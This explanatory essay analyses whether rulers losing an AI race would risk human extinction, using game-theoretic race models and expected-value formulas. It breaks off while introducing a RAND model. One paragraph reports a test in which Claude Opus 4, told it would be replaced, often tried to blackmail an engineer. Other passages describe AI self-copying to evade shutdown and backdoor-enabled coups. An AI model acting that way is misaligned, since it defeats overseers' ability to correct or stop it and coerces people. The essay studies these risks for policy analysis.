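# Authoritarian Leaders in an AI Race: Would They Risk Human Extinction to Avoid Losing?

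## The choice facing a ruler who is losing an AI race

A ruler whose rival may soon have superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) has roughly four options. He can concede and live with whatever order the rival imposes. He can bargain for a slower pace or a share of the benefits. He can obstruct the rival, by anything from hacking to bombing data centres. Or he can rush his own project, cutting the tests and safeguards that slow it down, in the hope of finishing first. Rushing could kill everyone, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligent system will do what its makers want. A ruler makes an extinction gamble if he rushes to gain a lasting advantage, knowing that there is a substantial probability of human extinction.

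Conceding, bargaining and obstructing all have problems. Conceding means trusting the winner. Bargaining could produce an arms-control deal, but the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such a deal would be very unstable in a close race, since either side could break out of it and a few months' head start might be decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that obstruction has precedents, since states have gone to war to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. But they are unsure whether cyberattacks would end an AI programme, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

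Rushing has a practical attraction because building AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Aschenbrenner described how a side that was behind could come out ahead by stealing the leading side's model and having it improve itself with less caution than its owner would have shown.

### What the terms mean

An AI race is a contest in which each side hurries its AI work because it fears the other will get there first. The side ahead is the frontrunner and the side behind is the laggard. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

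Fear seems to matter more here than any measured gap. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the policy researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, although evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models behind. The two countries may also be pursuing different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress.

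Superintelligence does not exist yet, so any example has to be imaginary. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated researchers, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist or engineer, inventing things, including weapons, day and night for whoever owns them. The term has recently become ambiguous because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, a usage that appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

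A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder lastingly dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years destroyed it in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors might find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones might disable its missiles.

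The Gulf War shows how lopsided a war can get, but it only partly fits the definition. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's victory did not remove Saddam Hussein, who ruled for another twelve years. The forecast itself is also disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts expect spies to erode any lead. If they are right, a ruler who is behind has much less to fear and much less reason to gamble, but he may still gamble if he believes Aschenbrenner.

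Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. For example, a company might decide to switch a system off, only to find that it has already copied itself onto computers in a dozen countries. Weaker versions of such behaviour have appeared in tests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic let its model Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. It was too weak for such tricks to work, but a superintelligence would not have that limitation.

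Amadori and colleagues write that losing control of AI could lead to permanent subjugation rather than extinction, though experts of this school most often predict extinction. The usual argument is that a system with goals of its own, even without malice, might use up resources that people need to live. Stephen Hawking compared this to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill.

### Wanting extinction, risking it, and not believing in it

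A ruler who rushes an AI project with thin safeguards may have one of three states of mind. He may want humanity to die out. He may want humanity to live, know that his project could kill it, and go ahead because losing looks worse to him than the risk. Or he may not believe in the danger. From the outside, the project can look the same in all three cases.

One way to tell these rulers apart is to imagine offering each a perfect safeguard that is free and causes no delay. The ruler who wants extinction would refuse it. The ruler who accepts the risk would take it eagerly. The ruler who doesn't believe in the risk would take it too, but would not accept even a week's delay to get it. The last two would also differ if the rival's project collapsed overnight. The ruler who accepted the risk could then slow down without losing, and presumably would, while the disbeliever would have no reason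 to because he wants the prize and sees no danger in pursuing it.

In this debate, people use the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to describe accepting risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which warns that officials in an AI race might reason in the same spirit and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind seemed unacceptable. Read literally, the slogan makes the much stronger claim that death is better than defeat. An official who would run a 15% risk of extinction to avoid defeat may still think defeat is far better than extinction, as long as he thinks victory is enough better than defeat to justify the risk.

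Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief is fairly harmless, since a ruler who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not race for it. It is worse to believe in superintelligence but not that control of it could fail. In the classification of expert opinion by Amadori and colleagues, this view belongs to the dominance doctrine, whose adherents think that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power and that its operators will be able to keep it under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and the power but expect control to fail. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of human work without overturning the balance of power or threatening the species.

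A ruler who holds the replacement doctrine has little to gain by gambling. One who fully accepts the dominance doctrine sees the prize and no danger, so he rushes. Strictly speaking, he isn't gambling with extinction, but everyone still dies if he is wrong. Only a ruler who believes in both the prize and the danger has to weigh one against the other.

### The ruler's interest and the state's

The ruler and his country should be treated as separate players, although the analysis so far has combined them. A state has an interest in things like its territory, its wealth and the safety of its people. The ruler may care about all of these, but he also wants to stay in office and stay alive. He can achieve both even when his country does badly, as Saddam Hussein did after Iraq's military defeat in 1991. A country can also benefit from a settlement that sends its dictator to prison.

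Superintelligence would increase what a ruler personally stands to gain from winning. Aschenbrenner argues that a robotic police and army, programmed to obey one man, would end the risk of coups and popular revolts and so make a dictatorship permanent, which no past dictator has managed. The dictator's subjects seem to gain little from that. But he could lose power even if his state won the race, for example to the person running the data centre. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever actually controls the system overturns every existing authority, perhaps through a back door that an engineer planted in it.

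How far a ruler's private interest drives policy depends on the regime. In a personalist regime, such as Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, one person rather than a party or junta controls appointments, policy and force. Under one-party rule, as in Vietnam, the party chooses its leaders, can replace them and expects to outlive them. A party leader who proposed risking human extinction for his own survival would need the support of colleagues who could hope to do fine after his fall. A personalist ruler has already removed the people who could refuse him. China has the institutions of a one-party state, but Aschenbrenner describes Xi Jinping as dictator for life, and a forecast of Chinese behaviour will depend a good deal on which description the forecaster finds more accurate.

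### A small race with numbers

In game theory, a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose the ruler's payoff is 0 for extinction and 1 for lasting victory. The value of conceding, L, is the ruler's payoff from living under a rival's lead. It falls between 0 and 1, and we can assume for now that it is 0.2. An expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A project with a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of victory has an expected value of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

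Now let two rulers start level, and let each choose between being careful and rushing. The numbers are invented.

- If both are careful, nobody dies and each has an even chance of winning. That is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 to each.
- If one rushes alone, he is sure to finish first, but there is a 20% chance that his system kills everyone. He gets 0.8. The careful ruler lives under his rival's lead if the world survives, which is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
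- If both rush, the odds of winning are even again, but with no slack for checking anything the risk of extinction climbs to 40%. Each gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

In the table, ruler A's payoff comes first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16, 0.8 |
| A rushes | 0.8, 0.16 | 0.36, 0.36 |

A player's best response is the choice that gets them the most, given what the other player does. If B is careful, A gets 0.8 by rushing and 0.6 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 0.36 by rushing and 0.16 by being careful. So rushing is A's best response whatever B does, and because B is in the same position, it is B's as well. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to rush. Although neither wants extinction or is mistaken about the danger,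 they end up with 0.36 each and a 40% chance of killing everybody, when both being careful would have given them 0.6 each and no risk.

If the technology stays the same but L rises to 0.7, perhaps because the likely winner has offered decent terms and the rulers believe him, being careful together is worth 0.85 to each, while rushing alone is still worth 0.8. Against a rival who rushes, holding back is worth 0.56 and joining in is worth 0.51. Being careful is now the best response in both cases, so the race stops. With these figures, this happens once L passes 0.6. The rulers stop racing because defeat looks less bad to them, even though the physical danger hasn't changed.

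The game simplifies a real race. The rulers choose once, at the same moment, and cannot talk to, spy on or attack each other. They also start level, but a ruler who is losing is already behind. If he is far enough behind, being careful gets him little more than L even when his rival is careful too.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

On November 21, 2026, two groups announced that they had checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. A mathematician at Anthropic had produced the proof in about six weeks with the company's model Claude, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. The next day Alexandr Wang, co-author of the 2025 strategy paper and now head of Meta's AI laboratory, published an essay arguing that AI could soon automate its own research and that the choices of the coming year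 would set humanity's course, as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) recounts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind the United States for now, and thirteen or fourteen if it could not follow American work so closely. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of mere months could be decisive once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week. None of this is evidence that any ruler is considering a gamble on human extinction, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence.

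Two questions remain. Would a ruler who believes in the danger, and thinks he is about to lose, gamble anyway? And does an ideological extremist, who might sacrifice millions of people for his cause, share the interest in human survival that ought to restrain everyone else? In the game, both rulers rank extinction as the worst outcome. That is surely right for an ordinary frightened dictator, but it is uncertain how much worse than defeat he considers extinction to be. It is less obvious that a zealot would rank extinction last at all.

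## When accepting a risk of extinction would be rational

A ruler can rank extinction as the worst possible outcome and still have reason to accept some chance of it. A refugee who boards an overcrowded boat makes the same kind of choice with her own life. Drowning is the worst thing that could happen to her, but staying is bad enough to justify the crossing. How much risk a ruler should accept depends on what happens if he refuses it, which is easiest to see if we treat his rival's behaviour as fixed. "Rational" here only means that he picks the option with the highest expected value by his own standards, even if those standards are monstrous and his choice is terrible for everybody else.

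### The highest acceptable risk

Suppose at first that a bid for victory either succeeds or kills everyone, and that the rival's project is perfectly safe. If victory is worth 1, extinction 0 and conceding L, then a bid that causes extinction with probability r has an expected value of 1 − r. So the ruler does better by gambling whenever r is below 1 − L. A ruler who would accept a 15% risk must put L below 0.85.

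L is the chance of victory at which a ruler would find two options equally good: conceding for certain, or a lottery that ends in either his lasting victory or extinction. If he is indifferent when victory has a 70% chance, his L is 0.7. Because L describes a person's preferences, nobody can infer it from a country's GDP or the size of its army. Two rulers in identical positions could have very different values of L.

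Real bids can also fail without killing anyone. The ruler might spend a fortune, make a powerful enemy and come second anyway. And conceding isn't safe if the rival's own project might kill everyone. Allowing for both possibilities takes four more numbers besides L:

- r is the probability that humanity goes extinct if the ruler makes his bid.
- w is the probability that he wins, provided that humanity survives the bid.
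- D is what life is worth to him if he bids, fails and survives.
- q is the probability that the rival's project causes extinction if he abstains.

If he bids, humanity survives with probability 1 − r, and he then gets either 1 or D. The bid is worth (1 − r) × [w + (1 − w)D]. If he abstains, he gets L as long as the rival's project doesn't kill him, which is worth (1 − q)L. He should gamble when

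(1 − r) × [w + (1 − w)D] > (1 − q)L.

Dividing both sides by the square bracket and rearranging turns this into r < r*, where

r* = 1 − (1 − q)L / [w + (1 − w)D].

This r* is the highest acceptable risk, the probability of extinction at which the leader is indifferent between gambling and conceding. If r* is negative, he should concede even if the bid carries no risk of extinction.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ruler has an even chance of winning (w = 0.5) and that a failed bid leaves him badly off (D = 0.1). The term in square brackets is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

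| | Conceding is tolerable (L = 0.6) | Conceding is dreadful (L = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful rival (q = 0.05) | no acceptable risk | about 65% |
| Reckless rival (q = 0.3) | about 24% | about 75% |

When the rival is fairly careful, a ruler with L = 0.6 gets 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 by conceding. That is more than the 0.55 he could get even from a bid that had no chance of killing anyone, so he refuses to gamble. A ruler with L = 0.2, perhaps because he expects to spend the rest of his life in prison, gets only 0.19 by conceding, so he should accept a risk of extinction of up to about 65%.

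If the rival becomes reckless, conceding is worth only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the ruler with L = 0.6, and he should accept a risk of up to about 24%. He refused to gamble before and is now willing to because staying out of the race is no longer safe, even though his preferences and the terms he expects from the winner haven't changed.

This effect is easy to overstate because r covers extinction from any source, including the rival's system. If that system has a 30% chance of killing everyone and still finishes first about half the time, it contributes roughly 15 percentage points to r before any risk from the ruler's own project is counted. His project can then add only about nine points before the total passes 24%.

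The threshold r* is the highest risk he could rationally accept, not a forecast of the risk he will run, because he usually has some choice about how hard to rush. Suppose the ruler with L = 0.2 and a fairly careful rival can choose between three programmes. A slow one has a 5% risk of extinction and a 20% chance of victory if humanity survives, which makes it worth 0.27. A fast one has a 30% risk and a 50% chance, worth 0.39. An all-out one has a 60% risk and an 80% chance, worth 0.33. All three beat conceding, but he should choose the fast one, so even a desperate ruler has reason to keep some of his safeguards.

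He also needs a realistic chance of winning. If w drops to 0.1, a bid with no risk of extinction is worth 0.19 to him, the same as conceding. A ruler who is hopelessly behind therefore gains nothing by risking extinction, however much he hates losing.

### Is there a lasting prize?

These calculations assume that a lasting victory is possible. Situational Awareness argues that it is, because automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Once they had solved robotics, the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. A country without this automation could not match that output, however hard it tried.

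Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. If AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels, dominating a country at level 15 might require reaching level 30, and a gap that large may be hard to open. Advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level, a one-level lead is enough. Catching up tends to be easier than pushing forward, partly because a laggard can train its systems on the outputs of the leader's. It can also steal the leader's model. The paper rates AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. If theft fails, the laggard can try sabotage or missiles. The paper also cites a reading of earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength would still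 depend largely on having great numbers of weapons, and robots that can build them have been slow to arrive.

The usual reply is that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, would open a huge gap before any of this mattered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and a system nobody controls gives nobody a strategic advantage. This is a good answer, and if it is right, a ruler can't assume a high w without also assuming a high r. But it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage, and they conclude only that one is less likely than people often suppose.

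If China could overtake the United States by stealing its model, as Aschenbrenner fears, someone could presumably do the same to China after it had won. To secure its victory, the winner would have to disable its rivals or prevent them from catching up while it was still ahead. So the dispute is largely about how long a lead would last and how much a government could do with it in that time.

A smaller prize reduces the acceptable risk by raising L. Suppose a ruler gives lasting domination 100 points, living under someone else's lasting domination 20 and extinction 0, so his L is 0.2. If leads are temporary, finishing first may be worth only 40 points and finishing second 30. His L is then 0.75, and with the other illustrative numbers unchanged, he shouldn't accept any risk.

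### What more power is worth to someone who already has a lot

Even if winning the race would bring great wealth and power, a leader who already has palaces, a private air fleet and an army may not gain much from it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) examines how much this kind of consideration matters for society as a whole. He imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and asks how long people should let it run. The figures are made up, as he says, but the answer varies enormously with how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

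In one version, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. In another version, the benefit of extra consumption fades faster and wellbeing has an upper limit. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. Even infinite wealth would justify little more risk, because their wellbeing can't rise past the limit. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't switch the AI on in either version.

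Richer people have more to lose by dying. Jones estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer. Someone very poor might sensibly risk her life for a chance to become rich, but a dictator who already lives like a billionaire should be among the last to take that gamble.

This argument is strong for luxuries but weaker for power. A dictator can't currently buy safety from his own generals, but an AI-run police force might provide it. He may also care about how history remembers him, or about territory he believes his country has lost. Jones's figures cover consumption, so we can't use them to determine whether the desire for these other things fades in the same way.

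Money also can't yet buy a much longer life, and the prospect of one greatly raises the risk of extinction that would be rational to accept. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR), Jones explains that if AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would jump from 4% to 25% or more, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a far higher figure from a cruder model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means living about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1400 > 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true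 for any risk below about 97%. By the same calculation, an elderly ruler with 12 years left could accept a risk of up to 99%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at those odds. His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. When he adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best policy is often a short delay. He also points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

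A more basic problem with the argument from long life is that a cure for ageing works whoever invents it. If the winner of the race shares the cure, the ruler gets his 1,400 years despite losing. If he cares only about years of life, his L is 1 when the winner shares the cure and less than 0.01 when the winner withholds it and he dies of old age. So the hope of a longer life gives him a reason to want somebody to build superintelligence and to oppose any permanent ban. It gives him a reason to gamble on building it first only if he expects the winner to kill him or withhold the cure. An ageing autocrat who has spent decades persecuting the winner's friends might well expect that.

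### Death or a smaller office

Some analyses assume that defeat is as bad as extinction instead of considering what it would be like. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into AI chips, uses a model in which a state dislikes being overpowered by a rival as much as it dislikes nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. Under this assumption, L is 0 and r* is 1, so the ruler should take any gamble that gives him a chance of winning.

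The same paper notes that making defeat less awful could make racing more tempting in some cases, because a state that races and loses is then better off too. In the formula, this is the effect of a higher D. The ruler with L = 0.6 and a fairly careful rival refused every gamble when D was 0.1. If the winner would treat him just as well after a failed bid as after a concession, D is also 0.6, the square bracket rises to 0.8, and he should accept a risk of about 29%. Generosity discourages the gamble only if those who concede get better terms than those who race and lose.

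Aschenbrenner proposes similar terms. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs, and offer them a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for accepting limits on the technology. A ruler who believed the offer would expect to keep his office, his country and probably his life, so his L might be quite high. If he thought it was a trick, he would have no reason to raise his L.

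Whether the risk is rational also depends on how much worse than defeat the ruler considers extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents a model in which winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and catastrophe carries a separate penalty. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that losing is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −4. Defeat is then four-fifths of the way from catastrophe to victory, which gives an L of 0.8 on the scale used here. A ruler can therefore regard defeat as a complete failure and still have very little reason to risk extinction to avoid it.

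### "Better dead than Red"

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite the Cold War slogan and warn of double-digit risks when discussing what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over all the research needed to build their successors. The first country to achieve this might gain a lead of years, perhaps a permanent one. They write that if several powers took such risks at once, the result would be a global game of Russian roulette. If three powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance of disaster would be about 27%, which is higher than the risk from pulling the trigger once on a six-shot revolver with one bullet.

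Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

A ruler can accept a 10% risk without having extreme preferences. With the illustrative numbers and a fairly careful rival, a ruler should accept it once L falls to about 0.52, which puts defeat about halfway between extinction and total victory. Compton's limit of three in a million, by contrast, requires unusual preferences. In the simple case where the bid either wins or kills everyone, that limit means an L of 0.999997. Only someone who thought the difference between winning and losing was trivial next to human survival would value defeat that highly.

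The slogan "Better dead than Red" is weak evidence about how leaders would behave. People who said it weren't choosing a probability, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as an analogy without claiming to have asked any officials. Their warning is also in some tension with their own view of the danger. They think a full-throttle recursion would probably end in loss of control, even with the best safeguards now available. A ruler who agreed with them and put the risk of extinction at 80% should refuse the gamble in every cell of the table above, including the one where conceding is dreadful and his rival is reckless. The gamble appeals to people who think the danger is real but moderate, so the higher the experts' estimates are, the more a leader has to discount them before he can persuade himself to take it.

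### When every option looks like a loss

So far the ruler has weighed each outcome by its probability and picked the option with the best total. *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, showed that people often don't choose this way. They asked students and university staff to make hypothetical choices about money, at a time when a typical Israeli family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Given a choice between 3,000 pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% took the certain 3,000. But when the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, so they accepted a larger average loss in exchange for a one-in-five chance of losing nothing.

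What people count as a loss depends on the starting point they compare it with. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine having received 1,000 pounds, then offered them either another 500 for certain or a coin toss for another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the 500. They told a different group to imagine having received 2,000 pounds, then offered them either a certain loss of 500 or a coin toss between losing 1,000 and losing nothing. In that group, 69% chose the coin toss. Both groups were choosing between the same final outcomes, 1,500 pounds for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

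A ruler who measures everything from the power he holds today will see conceding as a certain loss and a rushed bid to win as his one chance to avoid it. He may then accept a risk above r*. Given the same facts, a ruler who had already got used to the idea of coming second might see conceding as a way to keep his office, his palace and his life, and become cautious about risking them. On this account, the dangerous period comes just after a ruler realises he is losing, before he has adjusted to it.

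How far the finding applies to extinction is uncertain. Participants in the experiments risked only imaginary money. The preference for gambling also disappears when the chance of a large loss is very small: 83% of respondents would rather lose 5 pounds for certain than run a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 5,000. A ruler who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might therefore be more careful than the formula implies. The people who gambled are more like a ruler who already thinks some kind of disaster is likely. Even for him, the experiments only suggest the direction in which he will depart from r* and can't be used to estimate how far.

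### Refusing to put a price on extinction

A different objection is that nobody should be doing this arithmetic at all. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks readers whether they would ever accept a risk of human extinction for some benefit. Those who say yes might have approved the first atomic test while people still wondered whether it would ignite the atmosphere, or the first particle accelerator while they still wondered whether it would create a black hole. But there will always be another tempting project with a good argument behind it. If humanity accepts a 5% risk of extinction each time, it will more likely than not be extinct after 14 projects.

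A real difficulty for the r* calculation is that it treats the gamble as a single event after which the winner is safe for ever. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks of AI are not confined to one event. A ruler might be able to control the first system but not a later, more powerful one. If he survives his first bid, he will have to decide whether to build the next system, and the one after that. If each carries some risk, the prize is worth less than 1.

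But refusing to trade extinction against anything else doesn't guarantee restraint. A ruler who cares only about minimising the chance of extinction will compare r with q and ignore L. If he thinks his rival's project has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that rushing his own would bring the total risk down to 20%, he should rush. Two leaders who both follow this principle could still race each other, if each believes the other's engineers are less careful.

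The principle is also hard to follow strictly, since almost any large scientific project has some conceivable chance of ending in catastrophe. Even Compton's three in a million isn't zero. A milder view is that extinction is enormously, but not infinitely, worse than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote, and it fits the formula with L close to 1. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another LessWrong essay, gives the highest acceptable risk when the alternative is that nobody builds superintelligence. The limit is 10% if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A ruler who is sure that his rival will build it anyway has to compare his bid with defeat instead.

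Extinction is much worse than defeat mostly because billions of other people would die and no later generations would be born. A ruler may care about this, or at least about having a country and descendants to remember him. If he cares only about himself, extinction is no worse for him than his own execution. If he also expects the winner to execute him, his L is close to 0, and he has almost nothing to lose by risking everyone else's lives.

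## What race models predict for the side that is behind

So far we have treated the behavior of the ruler's rival as fixed, but in a race each side responds to the other. If the laggard skips safety work, the frontrunner may skip some too, and if the frontrunner slows down to be careful, the laggard may be tempted to speed up. Game theorists have built several small models of this. They invent most of the numbers, so we can't use the models to estimate how likely a disaster is, but the models show who has a reason to take risks and what would remove that reason.

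### How a laggard can create danger without winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning total safety. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, finishes first, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

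In the paper's model, each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, which runs from 0 to 1. At full enmity, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. If disaster means extinction, enmity is 1 − L. The paper leaves out enmity above 1, so its results cover a ruler who considers defeat as bad as extinction, but not one who considers it worse.

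Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the frontrunner leads by 0.4. If the frontrunner sets its safety level at s, its AI works with probability s, and the laggard must set its own level 0.4 lower to overtake. Overtaking is worth about s − 0.4 to the laggard, and letting the frontrunner win is worth sL, where L is the value to the laggard of losing to a working AI if winning with one is worth 1. The laggard should overtake if s − 0.4 > sL, or s > 0.4/(1 − L). So the frontrunner can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety level to 0.4/(1 − L), where overtaking stops being worthwhile.

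With a gap of 0.4 and L at 0.6, the frontrunner's safety level is 1, so it can take every precaution. If L is 0.2, the safety level is 0.5, and the world faces an even chance of disaster. If the gap then shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to almost 88%. The laggard still loses and never deploys anything, but the frontrunner causes the danger by rushing to stay ahead of a rival desperate to overtake it.

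In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that the laggard in the same situation chooses a safety level L times the frontrunner's. With a lead of 0.4 and L = 0.2, the frontrunner's safety level is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the laggard accepts a 90% risk of disaster. The formula for r*, the highest acceptable risk, also gives 90% for a ruler who is sure to win if he bids and whose rival has a 50% chance of killing everyone. At full enmity, the laggard takes no precautions at all.

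### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. By their formulas, two fully hostile teams whose capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 2 face no risk of disaster if neither knows its own capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both.

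A team that doesn't know either team's capability has little reason to cut corners. Reducing its safety slightly makes it slightly more likely to win, but it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk. With these numbers, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team at 0.4 takes far fewer precautions than a team at 1.6. A weak team's low safety usually does no harm because the team loses, but sometimes both teams are weak, and one of them wins. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from near ties.

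In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score only improves a state's odds. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. In a highly decisive race, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found with strongly hostile teams. When luck matters more, private knowledge is more dangerous. Two states that can see they are nearly level gain less by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful, while a weak state that can't see its rival becomes careful much more slowly.

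Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that the Soviet lead was imaginary, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is good evidence that fear of being behind makes governments hurry, but weaker evidence that they accept more danger, because Emery-Xu and colleagues don't show that the Americans skipped any safety work on the missiles.

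South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, but it kept the programme secret, so its rivals didn't know they had anything to catch up with. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States discovered that it was narrowly behind. It gave its delayed satellite project new priority and launched a satellite four months later.

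A leader who knows he is hopelessly behind in an AI race may give up. If he can see that he is close, he has reason to speed up, and if he can't see his rival's progress at all, he may assume the worst. How he feels about losing matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A large American lead might therefore calm a Chinese leader who expected tolerable treatment but alarm one who didn't.

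Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that autocrats mind disasters less than democratic leaders do, based on evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, this assumption makes a race more dangerous, partly because a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But a dictator who is careless with his soldiers' lives may still be very careful to avoid extinction, because it would kill him too.

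### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two evenly matched countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

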